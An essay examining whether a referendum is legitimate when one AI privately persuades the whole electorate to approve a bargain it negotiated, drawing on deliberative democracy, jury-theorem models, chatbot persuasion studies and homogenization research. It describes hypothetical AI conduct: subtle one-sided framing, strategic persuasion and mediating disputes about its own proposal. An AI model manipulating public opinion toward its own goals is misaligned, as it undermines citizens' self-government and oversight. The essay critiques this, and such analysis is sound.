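Deliberative democrats, the most famous of whom is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, think a vote gets much of its authority from the public discussion before it. Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, held that an outcome is legitimate only if it could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". Because the test says "could", an AI might reply that it has already worked out what equals would agree to. But Cohen also wanted people to do the arguing. In a passage quoted in Peter's *Deliberative democracy*, he describes citizens who justify the terms of their association to one another through public argument, and who regard their institutions as legitimate to the extent that they make free public deliberation possible.

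The example of Tom, a 58-year-old farm worker, shows what arguing in public adds. The AI told Nora that the bargain would eliminate 40,000 farm jobs and that the government would retrain the workers, and she thought that was fair. Tom knows that the nearest retraining centre is two hours away and that the last scheme found work for hardly anyone over fifty. He explained this to the AI and got a courteous answer, but Nora never heard about it because every voter talked only with the AI.

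If Nora and Tom had been in the same room, she would have learned something about his interests that the official estimate left out, and he could have answered the argument that persuaded her. The argument itself might also have changed, because it is much harder to tell farm workers that they will find other work than to tell Nora that they will. Speakers in public have to look for reasons that the people who will be worse off might accept.

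Tom would also have had some chance of persuading Nora, whereas in this campaign only the AI persuades anyone. That would worry Cohen, who argues in an extract in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) that gross inequalities of power undermine any confidence that joint reasoning will shape the result, and that people won't accept the discipline of reasoning together if they can escape its consequences. His example is a company that discusses labour standards with its workers but can still move its investment elsewhere. The AI has a similar freedom. It can lose the argument with Tom and move on to the next voter, and even if ten thousand farm workers show it that the retraining plan is hopeless, it doesn't have to change the bargain at all.

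It is hard to say how equal people's influence has to be. Peter argues that making political equality a condition of legitimacy leads to a dilemma once equality is spelled out, and the bargain shows how one could arise. If equality means that everyone has the same effect on other people's opinions, gifted speakers must keep quiet. If it means only that everyone is free to speak, Tom and the AI are already equals. Cohen avoids both extremes by focusing on gross inequality, which exists when one party holds millions of conversations.

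The French political theorist Bernard Manin thought free speech and a variety of opinions were not enough either. Manin (2017), in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, argues that somebody has to set opposing views against each other, for example by organizing debates unconnected to election campaigns. Among other benefits, arguing both for and against a decision treats the minority with respect. In the balanced conversation, a single speaker who favours one side presents both.

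Manin had argued decades earlier that legitimacy comes from the process by which people form their wills, not from the wills they already had. This helps the AI's defenders because it gives the original 60 percent no special status. Deliberative democrats expect people to change their minds. But it also means that the AI can't dismiss flaws in the process as minor, because the legitimacy has to come from that process.

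Jean-Jacques Rousseau took nearly the opposite view. He wanted citizens to have adequate information but to vote "without any communication among them" (Equality by Lot, *Rousseau's general will and sortition*, 2012). He expected the general will to emerge from the many small differences between them. Defenders of Condorcet's jury theorem like this passage because the theorem assumes independent judgments. Voters in the AI's campaign don't talk to one another either, but they have all talked at length to the same adviser. They therefore miss the benefits of discussion without getting the independence Rousseau wanted in exchange.

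The defender's best answer is that the AI could pass on what people tell it, such as telling Nora what Tom said about the retraining centre. It might do this better than a public meeting would. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position* that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and exclude many shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. Tom might never speak at a meeting but be happy to talk to a chatbot at midnight.

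If the AI did this for everyone, voters would learn much more about one another than they do in most referendums. But the AI would be choosing which few remarks out of millions to share while trying to get the bargain approved. Nora also couldn't ask Tom a question unless the AI put them in touch. If it did, it would be starting to organize public deliberation, and it would need to do that fairly as well.

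### Effects too small for any voter to notice

*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) helps explain how a campaign can be objectionable even if no single conversation is. It discusses targeted advertising, recommendation systems and news feeds, which use AI to analyse people's data and shape their behaviour. Most critics of these systems look for wrongs done to individuals, such as invasions of privacy. Benn and Lazar call this the interactional approach. They prefer a structural approach, which also considers who ends up with power, knowledge and resources, and includes effects that are small for each person but large in total.

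Suppose a country has 30 million voters, and the AI sounds slightly warmer when it describes the bargain's benefits than when it describes its drawbacks. Suppose this raises each voter's chance of saying yes by one percentage point. Nora can't complain much, since there is only a one in a hundred chance that it changed her vote, and her friends influence her more than that all the time. But the AI gains about 300,000 votes, enough to raise the yes vote from 49.5 to 50.5 percent and turn a defeat into a victory.

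A human canvasser with a warm voice has the same effect on people, but she meets only a few thousand of them, and the other side has warm-voiced canvassers too. The canvassers' quirks partly cancel out, while the AI has the same quirk in every conversation.

Individual permission doesn't solve the problem, and Benn and Lazar's discussion of privacy suggests why. A company might infer your sexuality from your music, podcasts and browsing, none of which is sensitive by itself. It can do this only because it has trained a model on data about many other people. If you had a right to control all the data behind the inference, you would have a right over other people's data and they would have the same right over yours, but you can't all have sole control of the same data. Something similar could happen in the campaign if the AI learns from each conversation which arguments work. Nora's consent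 to her own conversation doesn't cover the neighbours whom the AI will persuade more easily because of it.

According to Benn and Lazar, nobody has an individual right to a particular distribution of power. They contrast the abolition of slavery with campaigns for national self-determination. Abolitionists needed support to end slavery, but the claims of enslaved people were valid without it. In a campaign for self-determination, winning the support of others is part of what gives the cause its value. Benn and Lazar think objections to the structure of influence are like the campaign for self-determination, which means that a society has to decide collectively how much influence it will tolerate.

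The bargain becomes circular if a persuasive AI is talking to everyone while the public decides how much influence it may have, because the AI can influence that decision too. The public would have to decide before the campaign, or at least in a discussion that the AI didn't dominate.

### Was there a popular will to begin with?

All this assumes that ordinary politics gives the public some will of its own, which the AI's campaign then fails to respect. The economist Schumpeter (2006) made the most famous attack on that assumption in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, first published in 1942. He thought that even people who share a goal, such as health, would disagree about particular policies, such as vaccination. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2023) reprints his remark that the will of the majority is not the will of the people, which is "a mosaic" that the majority's will fails to represent.

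Schumpeter also doubted that most citizens have definite opinions about policy. He thought that politicians and interest groups largely manufacture the popular will, much as advertisers manufacture demand, but that voters can choose between leaders who compete for their votes. On this view, the original 60 percent opposition to the bargain was manufactured too, and the AI was only more effective than earlier persuaders.

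The political theorist Lisa Disch reaches a similar starting point without Schumpeter's low opinion of voters. Nearly everyone believes that representatives should respond to their constituents, a principle she calls the bedrock norm. Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022) explains that she thinks this norm assumes citizens form and fix their preferences before they engage with politics. Research on how citizens learn suggests otherwise. In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, Disch argues that political groups form and define their interests in response to messages and proposals from above. For example, farm workers may not think of themselves as a group with a view on international bargains until a union or a party tells them how this one would affect them.

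If that is right, it was a mistake to expect people to have independent preferences, and researchers who find that preferences depend on context haven't discovered a defect in voters. A representative always helps to create the constituency she speaks for, and an AI that creates a constituency for its bargain is doing what parties and unions have always done.

Other political scientists go further and reject deliberation as a model of democracy. They think it describes detached individuals looking for the best argument, while real politics consists of organized groups with interests competing for power. People learn what they want partly by belonging to a family, a church, a union or a party. They accept defeat because they expect to win later, and they compromise because they will have to deal with the same opponents again. A few hundred randomly chosen citizens who discuss a question for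 a single weekend can't replace this kind of politics.

One of their examples is ISAIAH, an organizing group in Minnesota that brings together churches, Islamic centres, Black barbershops, child-care providers and working-class white people in rural areas. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of the progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while much of the Muslim coalition and some of the rural members supported the ruling. The leaders of these groups had been meeting regularly for years, and after some hard discussions they stayed together without anyone having to set aside their own interests. The next year they were part of the campaign that won Minnesota one of the strongest social safety nets in the country, with a one-seat majority in the state senate.

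These critics are right that the deliberative ideal is too demanding to be a condition of consent. If a majority counts only when people have reasoned together as equals, free from the influence of power and party, probably no national referendum has ever counted, and it would be unfair to impose that requirement only on the AI's vote. But none of the three arguments shows that the 54 percent have consented.

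If Schumpeter's argument succeeds, it weakens the AI's case. The AI wanted the vote as evidence that the public had authorized the bargain, but if the popular will is always manufactured, a yes vote shows only that someone manufactured it successfully. Schumpeter could still defend elections as a peaceful way to choose leaders, who have rivals and have to face the voters again. The bargain has one persuader and no second vote, so it also lacks what he valued about elections.

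*Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) proposes a way to tell good representation from bad when there are no earlier preferences to compare it with. It judges legitimacy by reflexivity, roughly how well the political system as a whole lets people examine and challenge how others shape their views. That is a lower standard than Cohen's, and an ordinary noisy referendum with rival campaigns might meet it, but millions of private conversations with one AI probably wouldn't. When a party tells farm workers what their interests are, other parties and the workers themselves can hear it and object, whereas people outside Nora's conversation don't know what there is to object to.

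The argument from organized groups counts most heavily against the AI, even though it leaves room for passion, partisanship and self-interest, and so for much that deliberative democrats would criticize. An AI that wins its majority one voter at a time leaves those voters with nothing in common except their vote. If the bargain later hurts some of them, they have no organization in which to work out a response. The losing side also has little reason to keep cooperating if it can't hope to reverse the decision.

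The AI's defenders can use these arguments to reject a perfect discussion as the standard, but each argument introduces another standard that the campaign also fails. It fails mainly because a single AI does the persuading, in private, and the result is permanent. An AI that campaigned openly against strong rivals, for a law that the next parliament could repeal, would do much better by all of these standards.

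### Chatbots and deliberative polls

The defender might instead argue empirically that talking to an AI changes people's minds in much the same way as talking to fellow citizens does, so the difference between them matters only in theory. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested something close to this by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls.

In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organizers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions. The participants then receive balanced briefing materials, meet in small groups and question competing experts before giving their opinions again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Hewitt and colleagues used the results of four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with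 393 to 962 participants. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and how chatbots should behave.

They then recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each to one of the 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. The topic discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 percent of the people who had them said the conversation had changed their views.

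The proposals that gained support after the chatbot conversations tended to be the ones that had gained support in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for the general political questions (p = 0.02) and for the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). It also held within groups defined by party or by initial opinion. There was no sign of it in the control group, so discussing the topic, rather than merely using a chatbot, seems to have caused it. The six models had very similar effects, although people liked some much more than others.

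This is good news about ordinary assistants, because we would have reason to distrust chatbots that mostly pushed people away from the conclusions citizens reach after a weekend of briefing and discussion. But a significant association can still be weak. The chatbots and the polls may have moved people in opposite directions on many individual proposals, and the bargain could be one of those.

Two processes can move people in the same direction for different reasons. Suppose a deliberative poll raises support for a benefit reform by half a point on a ten-point scale, because taxpayers met people who live on benefits and heard how the present rules affect them. A chatbot might produce the same shift by citing a statistic, and a comparison of the two shifts would give the same result even if the statistic were made up. The briefing materials and the chatbot's training data could also contain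 the same expert opinions, in which case the match would show only that both groups had heard from the same experts.

Hewitt and colleagues caution that a match doesn't imply the same underlying mechanisms, and that chatbots may shape beliefs through very different conversational routes. The polls reduced the spread of opinion but the chatbots didn't, which suggests that the routes do differ. They also warn developers not to train models to match the polls. An AI trained this way could steer people to the predicted result by any means, much as it could with Nora's endorsement.

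The models in this experiment also had nothing to gain. Hewitt and colleagues think it would be especially worrying if a model pushed people away from the result of a deliberative poll in a direction that benefited the model's developer. For the bargain, a mismatch would be more informative than a match. If 500 citizens discussed the bargain for a weekend and turned against it while the AI's listeners were turning in favour, the AI would need to explain the difference. If both groups turned in favour, voters would have some evidence that the bargain had merit, but Nora still wouldn't have heard from Tom.

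### AI as a go-between

Perhaps an AI could let Nora hear from Tom. Deliberative polls reach a few hundred people and citizens' assemblies usually between 50 and 200, as Enríquez and colleagues note, mainly because they need venues, trained facilitators and payments to participants. Researchers have been testing whether language models can do part of the facilitators' work.

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, describes several early attempts to use AI in discussions. In one, a model suggested more polite wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and when they did, they found the conversations better and showed more respect for their opponents' right to disagree. In another, adding a language model to mixed-gender groups of Afghan citizens widened the range of ideas the women contributed.

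The most famous system of this kind is the Habermas Machine of 2024, which looks for common ground between people who disagree. As Summerfield and colleagues describe it, the members of a group write down their opinions privately, and a model trained for the purpose writes a collective statement that as many of them as possible will endorse. People preferred these statements to ones written by humans, and the statements helped them converge on one side of the argument.

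Habermas might have had mixed feelings about the machine's name, because the members of the group don't have to answer one another. The machine reads their opinions and writes a statement of what they have in common. That may be very useful to people who are tired of shouting, but Tom and Nora might both accept the statement because it is vague. Both could accept "The government should support farm workers fairly," for example. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) raises this possibility about AI-written compromises in general.

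A single statement also tends to favour the majority. Generative Social Choice, which Lazar and Manuali discuss, addresses this by producing several statements and guaranteeing representation to any group that is large enough to deserve a statement and whose members agree enough to share one. If 100 people are to get five statements, for example, 20 who think alike deserve one. When the researchers tried the method on abortion policy, 84 percent of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. The method protects the farm workers if there are enough of them, but it doesn't protect a handful of people who have noticed a serious flaw in clause 12.

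More recent work focuses on scale. Enríquez and colleagues want to use AI to prompt people to reflect before they post, summarize thousands of contributions and keep the discussion civil. Each extra participant would then require only a little more computing, and ordinary people would still do the arguing and the deciding. They admit that summaries are a weak point, because minority opinions tend to be under-represented both in models' training text and in the summaries they write.

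The problem is more serious if the mediator is also the AI that negotiated the bargain. It would decide which of Tom's points to pass on to Nora, how to word them, and when the two had found common ground. Even if it were honest, it would be mediating a dispute about its own work. A different AI, run by somebody with no stake in the result, could do the same job and arouse much less suspicion, though people might still accuse it of bias.

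### Keeping language models out of the decision

Lazar and Manuali think that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, however useful they are elsewhere. They start from six benefits of democracy. It treats citizens as equals, authorizes those in power and holds them to account, and lets people exercise civic virtue by taking part. It also helps people with opposed interests live together, gives them a chance to change their minds by engaging with one another, and draws on their collective knowledge.

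Lazar and Manuali's main argument concerns why the losing side should accept a decision. Suppose a model reads everybody's opinions and announces the policy that best reflects them, and you are in the minority. After a majority vote, anyone can see how the votes led to the result and understand why the larger number won. Nobody can inspect the model's decision in the same way. It might have come out differently on another run, the model may be biased, and when the stakes are high, people will try to trick it with hidden instructions. A procedure for settling disputes between hostile groups has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. Lazar and Manuali think a majority vote with constitutional protections meets these requirements, and that language models don't and perhaps never will.

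Lazar and Manuali also object to AI agents that would vote or negotiate for people by predicting their preferences. Such an agent might represent someone more faithfully than most politicians do, but it would usually start from a fixed survey of what she wants, and she would lose the chance to change her mind by meeting people who disagree with her. Lazar and Manuali value these exchanges even when they don't lead to a better decision. When Nora sees the matter from Tom's point of view and adjusts her opinion, the two move closer together, and the decision they reach is more their own.

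Two of their points are weaker than the rest. They complain that models summarize long documents badly, which was a fair criticism in 2024 but depends on how good the models are. They also suspect, but only suspect, that people compromise more readily face to face than online. The argument about the losers doesn't depend on either point, and Tom still couldn't inspect the system even if its summary were perfect.

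In the bargain, the AI puts its proposal to a plain majority vote, which is the procedure Lazar and Manuali recommend. It doesn't count the votes or announce what the public wants, and Tom can at least check that 54 to 46 is a majority. Lazar and Manuali's argument therefore counts much less against the bargain than against an AI that skips the vote and relies on idealized consent or extrapolated volition.

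The AI did its persuading in what they call the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and criticize those in power. They welcome language models there and hope the models will translate, explain government services, moderate discussions and choose what people see online more sensibly than social media does. They even mention with approval that models have persuaded people to abandon conspiracy theories by using tailored counterarguments. So their distinction between formal and informal politics doesn't rule out the AI's campaign.

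Their reasons for drawing the line apply to the campaign better than the line itself does. They want people to change their preferences through contact with opponents, but Nora changed hers over several evenings of conversation with the AI, which brought her closer to its opinion of the bargain and no closer to Tom. They also want the losers to have a reason to accept defeat, and a correct count gives Tom only part of one. He could still reasonably say that he lost to people who never heard his answer, and that the only party that heard it was trying to get the bargain passed.

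## Whether mass persuasion makes opinion more uniform

The public was 60 to 40 against the bargain before the campaign and 54 to 46 in favour afterwards, so opinion is now slightly more divided. This doesn't suggest that the country has come to think alike, as people who worry about one AI talking to a whole country often expect. But nearly everyone has now heard about the bargain from the same speaker, and a vote count can't show that kind of uniformity.

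### Conclusions, reasons and sources

Homogenization occurs when people across a population become more alike in what they conclude, why they conclude it, or whom they rely on for information. Any of these can change without the others.

Agreement on conclusions is the easiest kind of uniformity to see and often the least worrying. Almost everyone opposes slavery, and that agreement doesn't make people think less of laws against it. Agreement is a problem when the shared conclusion is mistaken, because few people are left who might say so or organize a reversal.

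A majority is fragile when all its members vote for the same reason. Suppose everyone who voted yes relied on the AI's estimate that the bargain will pay for thirty hospitals. If the estimate is wrong, all 54 percent voted yes because of the same mistake. If some had voted yes because of the hospitals, others because of trade and others because of national security, only the first group would have been misled.

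People can have different reasons for an opinion and still rely on the same source. The AI might tell Nora about hospitals and her brother about trade, taking both figures from the same economic forecast. A pollster would record two different reasons, but one error in the forecast would mislead them both. Voters are likely to overlook this. Enríquez and colleagues list "correlation neglect", which is treating sources that repeat each other as if they were independent, among the obstacles to good deliberation. If Nora hears the hospital estimate from the AI, her sister and a colleague, she may feel that three sources have confirmed it, even though her sister and the colleague also got it from the AI.

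A majority vote has authority partly because it combines many people's judgments. A shared source can take away a surprising amount of that.

### One adviser and 1,001 voters

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of 1,001 voters who are each right 55 percent of the time will be right 99.9 percent of the time, but only if they judge independently. Suppose instead that each voter has a 20 percent chance of copying one adviser's answer and otherwise uses her own judgment. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes this opinion leader model as a standard way to represent dependence between voters.

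- If the adviser is right, each voter is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64, and the majority is almost certain to be right.
- If the adviser is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. About 440 of the 1,001 vote correctly, while a majority needs 501. The majority is right less than once in 10,000 times.

So the majority is right exactly when the adviser is. If the adviser is no better than anyone else, the electorate's reliability falls from 99.9 percent to 55 percent, the same as that of one voter deciding alone.

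It takes far fewer than 20 percent to do this. If a share π of voters copies a wrong adviser, the rest can outvote them only when (1 − π) × 0.55 is more than 0.5, so π must be less than one eleventh, or about 9 percent. Karge gives the threshold more generally as Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is a voter's probability of choosing the right answer minus the probability of choosing a wrong one. Here Δp is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, which again gives about 9 percent.

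| Chance that a voter copies the adviser | Majority right when the adviser is wrong | Majority right overall, if the adviser is right 55% of the time | Majority right overall, if the adviser is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 38% | 72% | 94% |
| 15% | 2% | 56% | 90% |
| 20% | Less than 0.01% | 55% | 90% |

With millions of voters the change is much more sudden. Just below 9 percent, the majority is nearly always right whatever the adviser thinks, and just above it, the adviser decides the outcome. The threshold is higher for better-informed voters, rising to 29 percent if each is right 70 percent of the time.

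The last column shows that good advice can make the electorate less reliable even when it makes each voter more reliable. If each voter has a 20 percent chance of copying an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time, her own reliability rises from 55 to 62 percent, so asking the adviser is sensible. But the electorate's reliability falls from 99.9 to 90 percent.

Nobody would notice this from the way people vote. Karge shows that if the adviser is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². When π is 20 percent, the correlation is 0.04, and two voters agree 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.5 percent if they voted independently. At the tipping point the correlation is less than 0.01.

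The AI offering the bargain is worse than an ordinary adviser in one respect, because it recommends voting yes whether or not the bargain is good. If 20 percent of voters copy it, a good bargain gets about 64 percent of the vote. A bad one gets 56 percent, because 45 percent of the other voters also vote yes (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45). The bargain passes either way, so its passing is no evidence that it is good.

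These figures are for a worst case, in which followers copy the adviser without thinking. Nora listened to the AI for several evenings and might have caught some of its mistakes. The figures also apply only to questions with a right answer, and this question may not have one if it depends on how to weigh lives against self-government.

### Estlund's defence of opinion leaders

*Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) argues that voters can share an influence and still be independent in the sense the jury theorem requires. Many writers have concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to real democracies. John Rawls, for example, thought that votes are clearly not independent, because discussion influences them. But the theorem requires only that learning that Ann is right doesn't change the probability that Ben is right. Ann and Ben meet this condition if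 both sometimes follow a leader who is never wrong and each picks the occasions at random.

He also gives an example in which a leader is right 80 percent of the time, and Ann and Ben are each right 60 percent of the time and each agree with the leader 60 percent of the time.

| | Both voters right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 26% | 48% | 6% |
| Leader wrong | 10% | 0% | 10% |

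Ann and Ben are both right in 26 + 10 = 36 percent of cases. This equals 0.6 × 0.6, the product of their individual chances of being right, so their judgments are independent. Estlund compares them with voters who pay no special attention to the leader and are right only 55 percent of the time. Following a better-informed leader has made Ann and Ben more accurate, and their judgments are still independent of each other.

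The example is correct, but it depends on a strange pattern. When the leader is wrong, Ann and Ben always vote the same way. When the leader is right, they agree only 40 percent of the time (32 cases out of 80), though two equally reliable people who chose separately would agree 53 percent of the time. The extra agreement when the leader is wrong cancels out the shortfall when the leader is right.

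Two voters can disagree often enough to cancel the effect of a shared leader, but 1,001 can't. If 1,001 people choose between two options, even the closest possible split, 501 to 500, leaves almost half of all pairs in agreement, so the average pair can't agree only 40 percent of the time. In a large electorate there is almost nothing to cancel the leader's effect, so voters who follow a fallible leader more than chance would predict can't also be independent. Estlund has shown that influence and independence are compatible in principle, and that a good leader can make individual voters better. Neither point makes the votes independent in a referendum where a fifth of the country copies the AI.

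A stronger defence is that voters were never independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but doesn't make the votes statistically independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and a language. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) adds advertising and promotional campaigns to these shared influences. On this view, the 99.9 percent figure was never realistic. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) offer a more modest theorem instead, in which large crowds make mistakes but still do better than small groups.

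The number of separate influences is therefore the important quantity. Suppose there are five advisers instead of one, that they don't consult one another, and that each voter has a 4 percent chance of copying each of them. As many people copy somebody as before, and each adviser is still right only 55 percent of the time. But the majority is now usually right even when three of the five advisers are wrong, and it is right about 85 percent of the time overall rather than 55.

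Five AI models might not work this way, though five newspapers might. Hewitt and colleagues compared six models with deliberative polls and found that the models moved people's opinions in almost the same way. They also cite earlier findings that the political biases of different models are highly correlated. If a country's citizens use six different assistants, the effect on their opinions may be closer to that of one adviser than six. But the models may have had similar effects because they reported the same true facts, and the experiment does not distinguish this explanation from shared bias.

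### Experiments on wording and choices

Most research on AI and uniformity measures something other than political opinion. The best-known claim, made by Jiang and colleagues in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), is that each language model repeats itself and that different models produce similar text. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

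Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked this and found the evidence weaker than it looked. In responses from the original researchers, 90 percent compared time to a river, only 3 percent compared it to something related to weaving, and the rest made many rarer comparisons, so the responses didn't form two groups. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried. The original paper had compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ more. Compared with answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, the models' answers were still two to three times as likely to pass the paper's threshold for being very similar. But nobody had asked humans for metaphors, so it is unclear whether people would have been more original.

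So the finding of some similarity in the models' text holds up despite the criticism. That does not show that the electorate will become uniform, since people can read the same overused metaphor and vote differently.

Models also produce too little variety when they imitate people's opinions, according to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025). This is again a finding about models, but it matters when an AI uses simulated voters to predict what the public would approve. If nearly all of the country's simulated voters come to accept the bargain, some of that agreement may come from the model's lack of variety.

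People who write with AI produce more similar writing. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews this research and distinguishes variety in language, perspective and reasoning. In one experiment it describes, Indian participants who used AI to write about subjects such as food produced essays more like those of Americans, with fewer references to local rituals and symbols. In another, people who used ChatGPT to generate ideas had more ideas, in more detail, but the ideas varied less. If thousands of people ask an AI for arguments about the bargain, each may get a longer list while the country as a whole has fewer arguments to draw on.

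Only one of the relevant experiments in the review measured opinions directly. Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an assistant that favoured one side, and the participants' answers to a survey afterwards had shifted towards that side. This shift does not by itself show that opinions became more uniform, because if everyone moves five points in the same direction, they remain as far apart as before.

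In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages for 1,000 users who had followed both pages in each pair. The model tended to choose the more popular page. Giving it information about the user reduced this tendency by more than half, but it then chose from a narrower range of topics for each person. In a second experiment, with films, books and podcasts, the personalized AI's choices were less popular than people's own, so personalization can even increase the differences between people.

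The AI in these experiments made choices for people, so nobody's tastes changed. The results would be more relevant to a country where AI agents vote on citizens' behalf than to one where citizens talk to an AI and then vote.

### What happens to opinions after a conversation

Two experiments come closer to answering the question, with opposite results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 Americans each faced ten of thirty decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI for about three minutes or went straight to their decision.

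The AI was sycophantic, in that about 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the way the person was already leaning. Even so, talking to it narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 percent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected the gap to widen. The gap clearly or marginally narrowed in ten of the thirty decisions and widened in one. Telling the AI to be even more flattering weakened the effect but still left people no further apart than having no conversation did.

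Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something useful and discounted the AI's flattery. People who talked to the AI did better on the questions that had a right answer, and opinions converged more when the AI stated more facts. This homogenization of conclusions seems healthy, but it carries the risk described in the adviser calculation, since people who converge because they trust the same facts will also converge if those facts are wrong.

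Hewitt and colleagues found instead that political opinions became more varied after people discussed a policy with a chatbot. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 on a ten-point scale for general political questions and by 0.10 for questions about chatbots, whereas in the deliberative polls it had fallen by 0.13. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations left it about the same.

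Opinions were clearly more spread out after the conversations than before, but the difference from the control group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Some of the rise may come from asking people the same questions twice, and there may be no real increase to explain. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, but the other experiment makes that less convincing, because its AI was also sycophantic and brought opinions closer together. Sycophancy may work differently on political topics, where people have party loyalties.

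We have no good evidence that ordinary assistants make people's political conclusions more uniform. But those assistants weren't being used to campaign for anything. An AI that urges everyone to vote yes should bring attitudes closer together at first, because opponents have further to move than supporters. If each opponent's support rises from 25 to 45 out of 100 and each supporter's rises from 75 to 80, the gap shrinks from 50 points to 35, although every opponent still votes no.

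### Why a persuader may prefer a divided country

In the simplest version of Kunievsky's model, described earlier, a persuader that lacks a majority moves opinion to an even split and stops. In his full model, a persuader that already has a large majority may spend money to make it smaller.

Suppose 80 percent of the public supports a policy that the persuader wants this year, but there is an even chance that the persuader will want the opposite policy next year. Moving opinion by x percentage points costs x², and getting the policy it wants is worth 1,600 each year, so the persuader would be willing to move opinion by up to 40 points.

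- If it does nothing, it wins this year for free. Next year there is a one in two chance that it has to bring support down from 80 to 50 percent, which costs 30² = 900. The expected cost is 450.
- If it brings support down to 70 percent now, that costs 10² = 100, and it still wins this year. Next year there is a one in two chance that it has to move opinion another 20 points, at a cost of 400. The expected total is 100 + 200 = 300.

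Seventy percent is the cheapest target. The persuader therefore argues against a policy it favours and is about to win, because a narrowly divided public is easier to turn around later. Kunievsky calls this the polarization pull. He proves that a lone persuader never moves opinion further from an even split, however many years it looks ahead, and that opinion stays at an even split once it reaches one. When persuasion gets cheaper, as it may with AI, opinion moves towards an even split faster.

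This changes when two persuaders with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly divided public is then a danger to the one in office, because the other can win it over cheaply at the next turn. So the one in office may try to build a majority so large that the rival won't find it worth overturning. With the same costs, that takes 90 percent support, since moving opinion 40 points back to the middle would cost the rival all of the 1,600 it stood to gain. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-locks". They make the public more united, at least on the question itself.

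If persuasion cost four times as much, 70 percent support would be enough to deter the rival. If it cost half as much, even unanimous support wouldn't deter the rival, who could afford to move opinion by more than 50 points. As persuasion gets cheaper, the majority needed for deterrence grows until no majority is large enough, and then both sides go back to keeping the public near an even split. Kunievsky finds the same pattern when the rivals look far ahead, though he shows this numerically for particular costs and payoffs and doesn't prove it in general.

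The bargain doesn't quite fit either version, because the AI has to win only once. It doesn't need a public that is easy to turn around or a majority too large for a rival to overturn. The model would predict a narrow win, perhaps with a few points to spare in case the polls were wrong. A result of 54 to 46 looks a lot like that, but it also looks like any close referendum, so nobody could use it as evidence of what the AI was doing.

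Kunievsky measures polarization only by how far the public is from unanimity on a yes-or-no question. His model leaves out people's reasons and sources. But a persuader can hold a country at an even split only if it can reach enough people to move opinion whenever it likes, so people who disagree sharply may still be unusually alike in whom they listen to.

### Telling agreement from a common cause

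Mass persuasion by AI is most likely to produce uniform sources, and a country might well have them before any campaign begins. Uniform reasons are also fairly likely. The persuasion experiments found that an AI gains very little by tailoring its arguments to each listener, so it will probably give everyone the same few strong facts. The exception is a persuader that needs votes from groups who want opposite things, such as the cautious and open voters on immigration. Uniform conclusions should be rarer, and we expect them mainly when the facts settle the question, or when the persuader needs much more than a bare majority because the rules require it or a rival is waiting.

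If agreement does appear, its value may depend on how people reached it. Enríquez and colleagues warn that an AI that manufactures consensus through persuasion may get agreement without the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and ultimately binding. For them, it matters that citizens do the work themselves. Even someone who only wants the vote to be a reliable judgment needs to know whether many people reached the same view independently or took it from one source.

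Shared mistakes are the best evidence that people got their beliefs from the same source. Teachers who suspect copying look for them, because pupils can arrive at the right answer separately but seldom at the same odd wrong one. Suppose the AI mistakenly told voters that the nearest retraining centre is twenty minutes from Tom's village, when it is two hours away. If a survey finds that a third of the country believes it is twenty minutes away, those people almost certainly got the figure from the AI, directly or through somebody else. A shared correct belief is much weaker evidence of copying, because people may have arrived at it separately.

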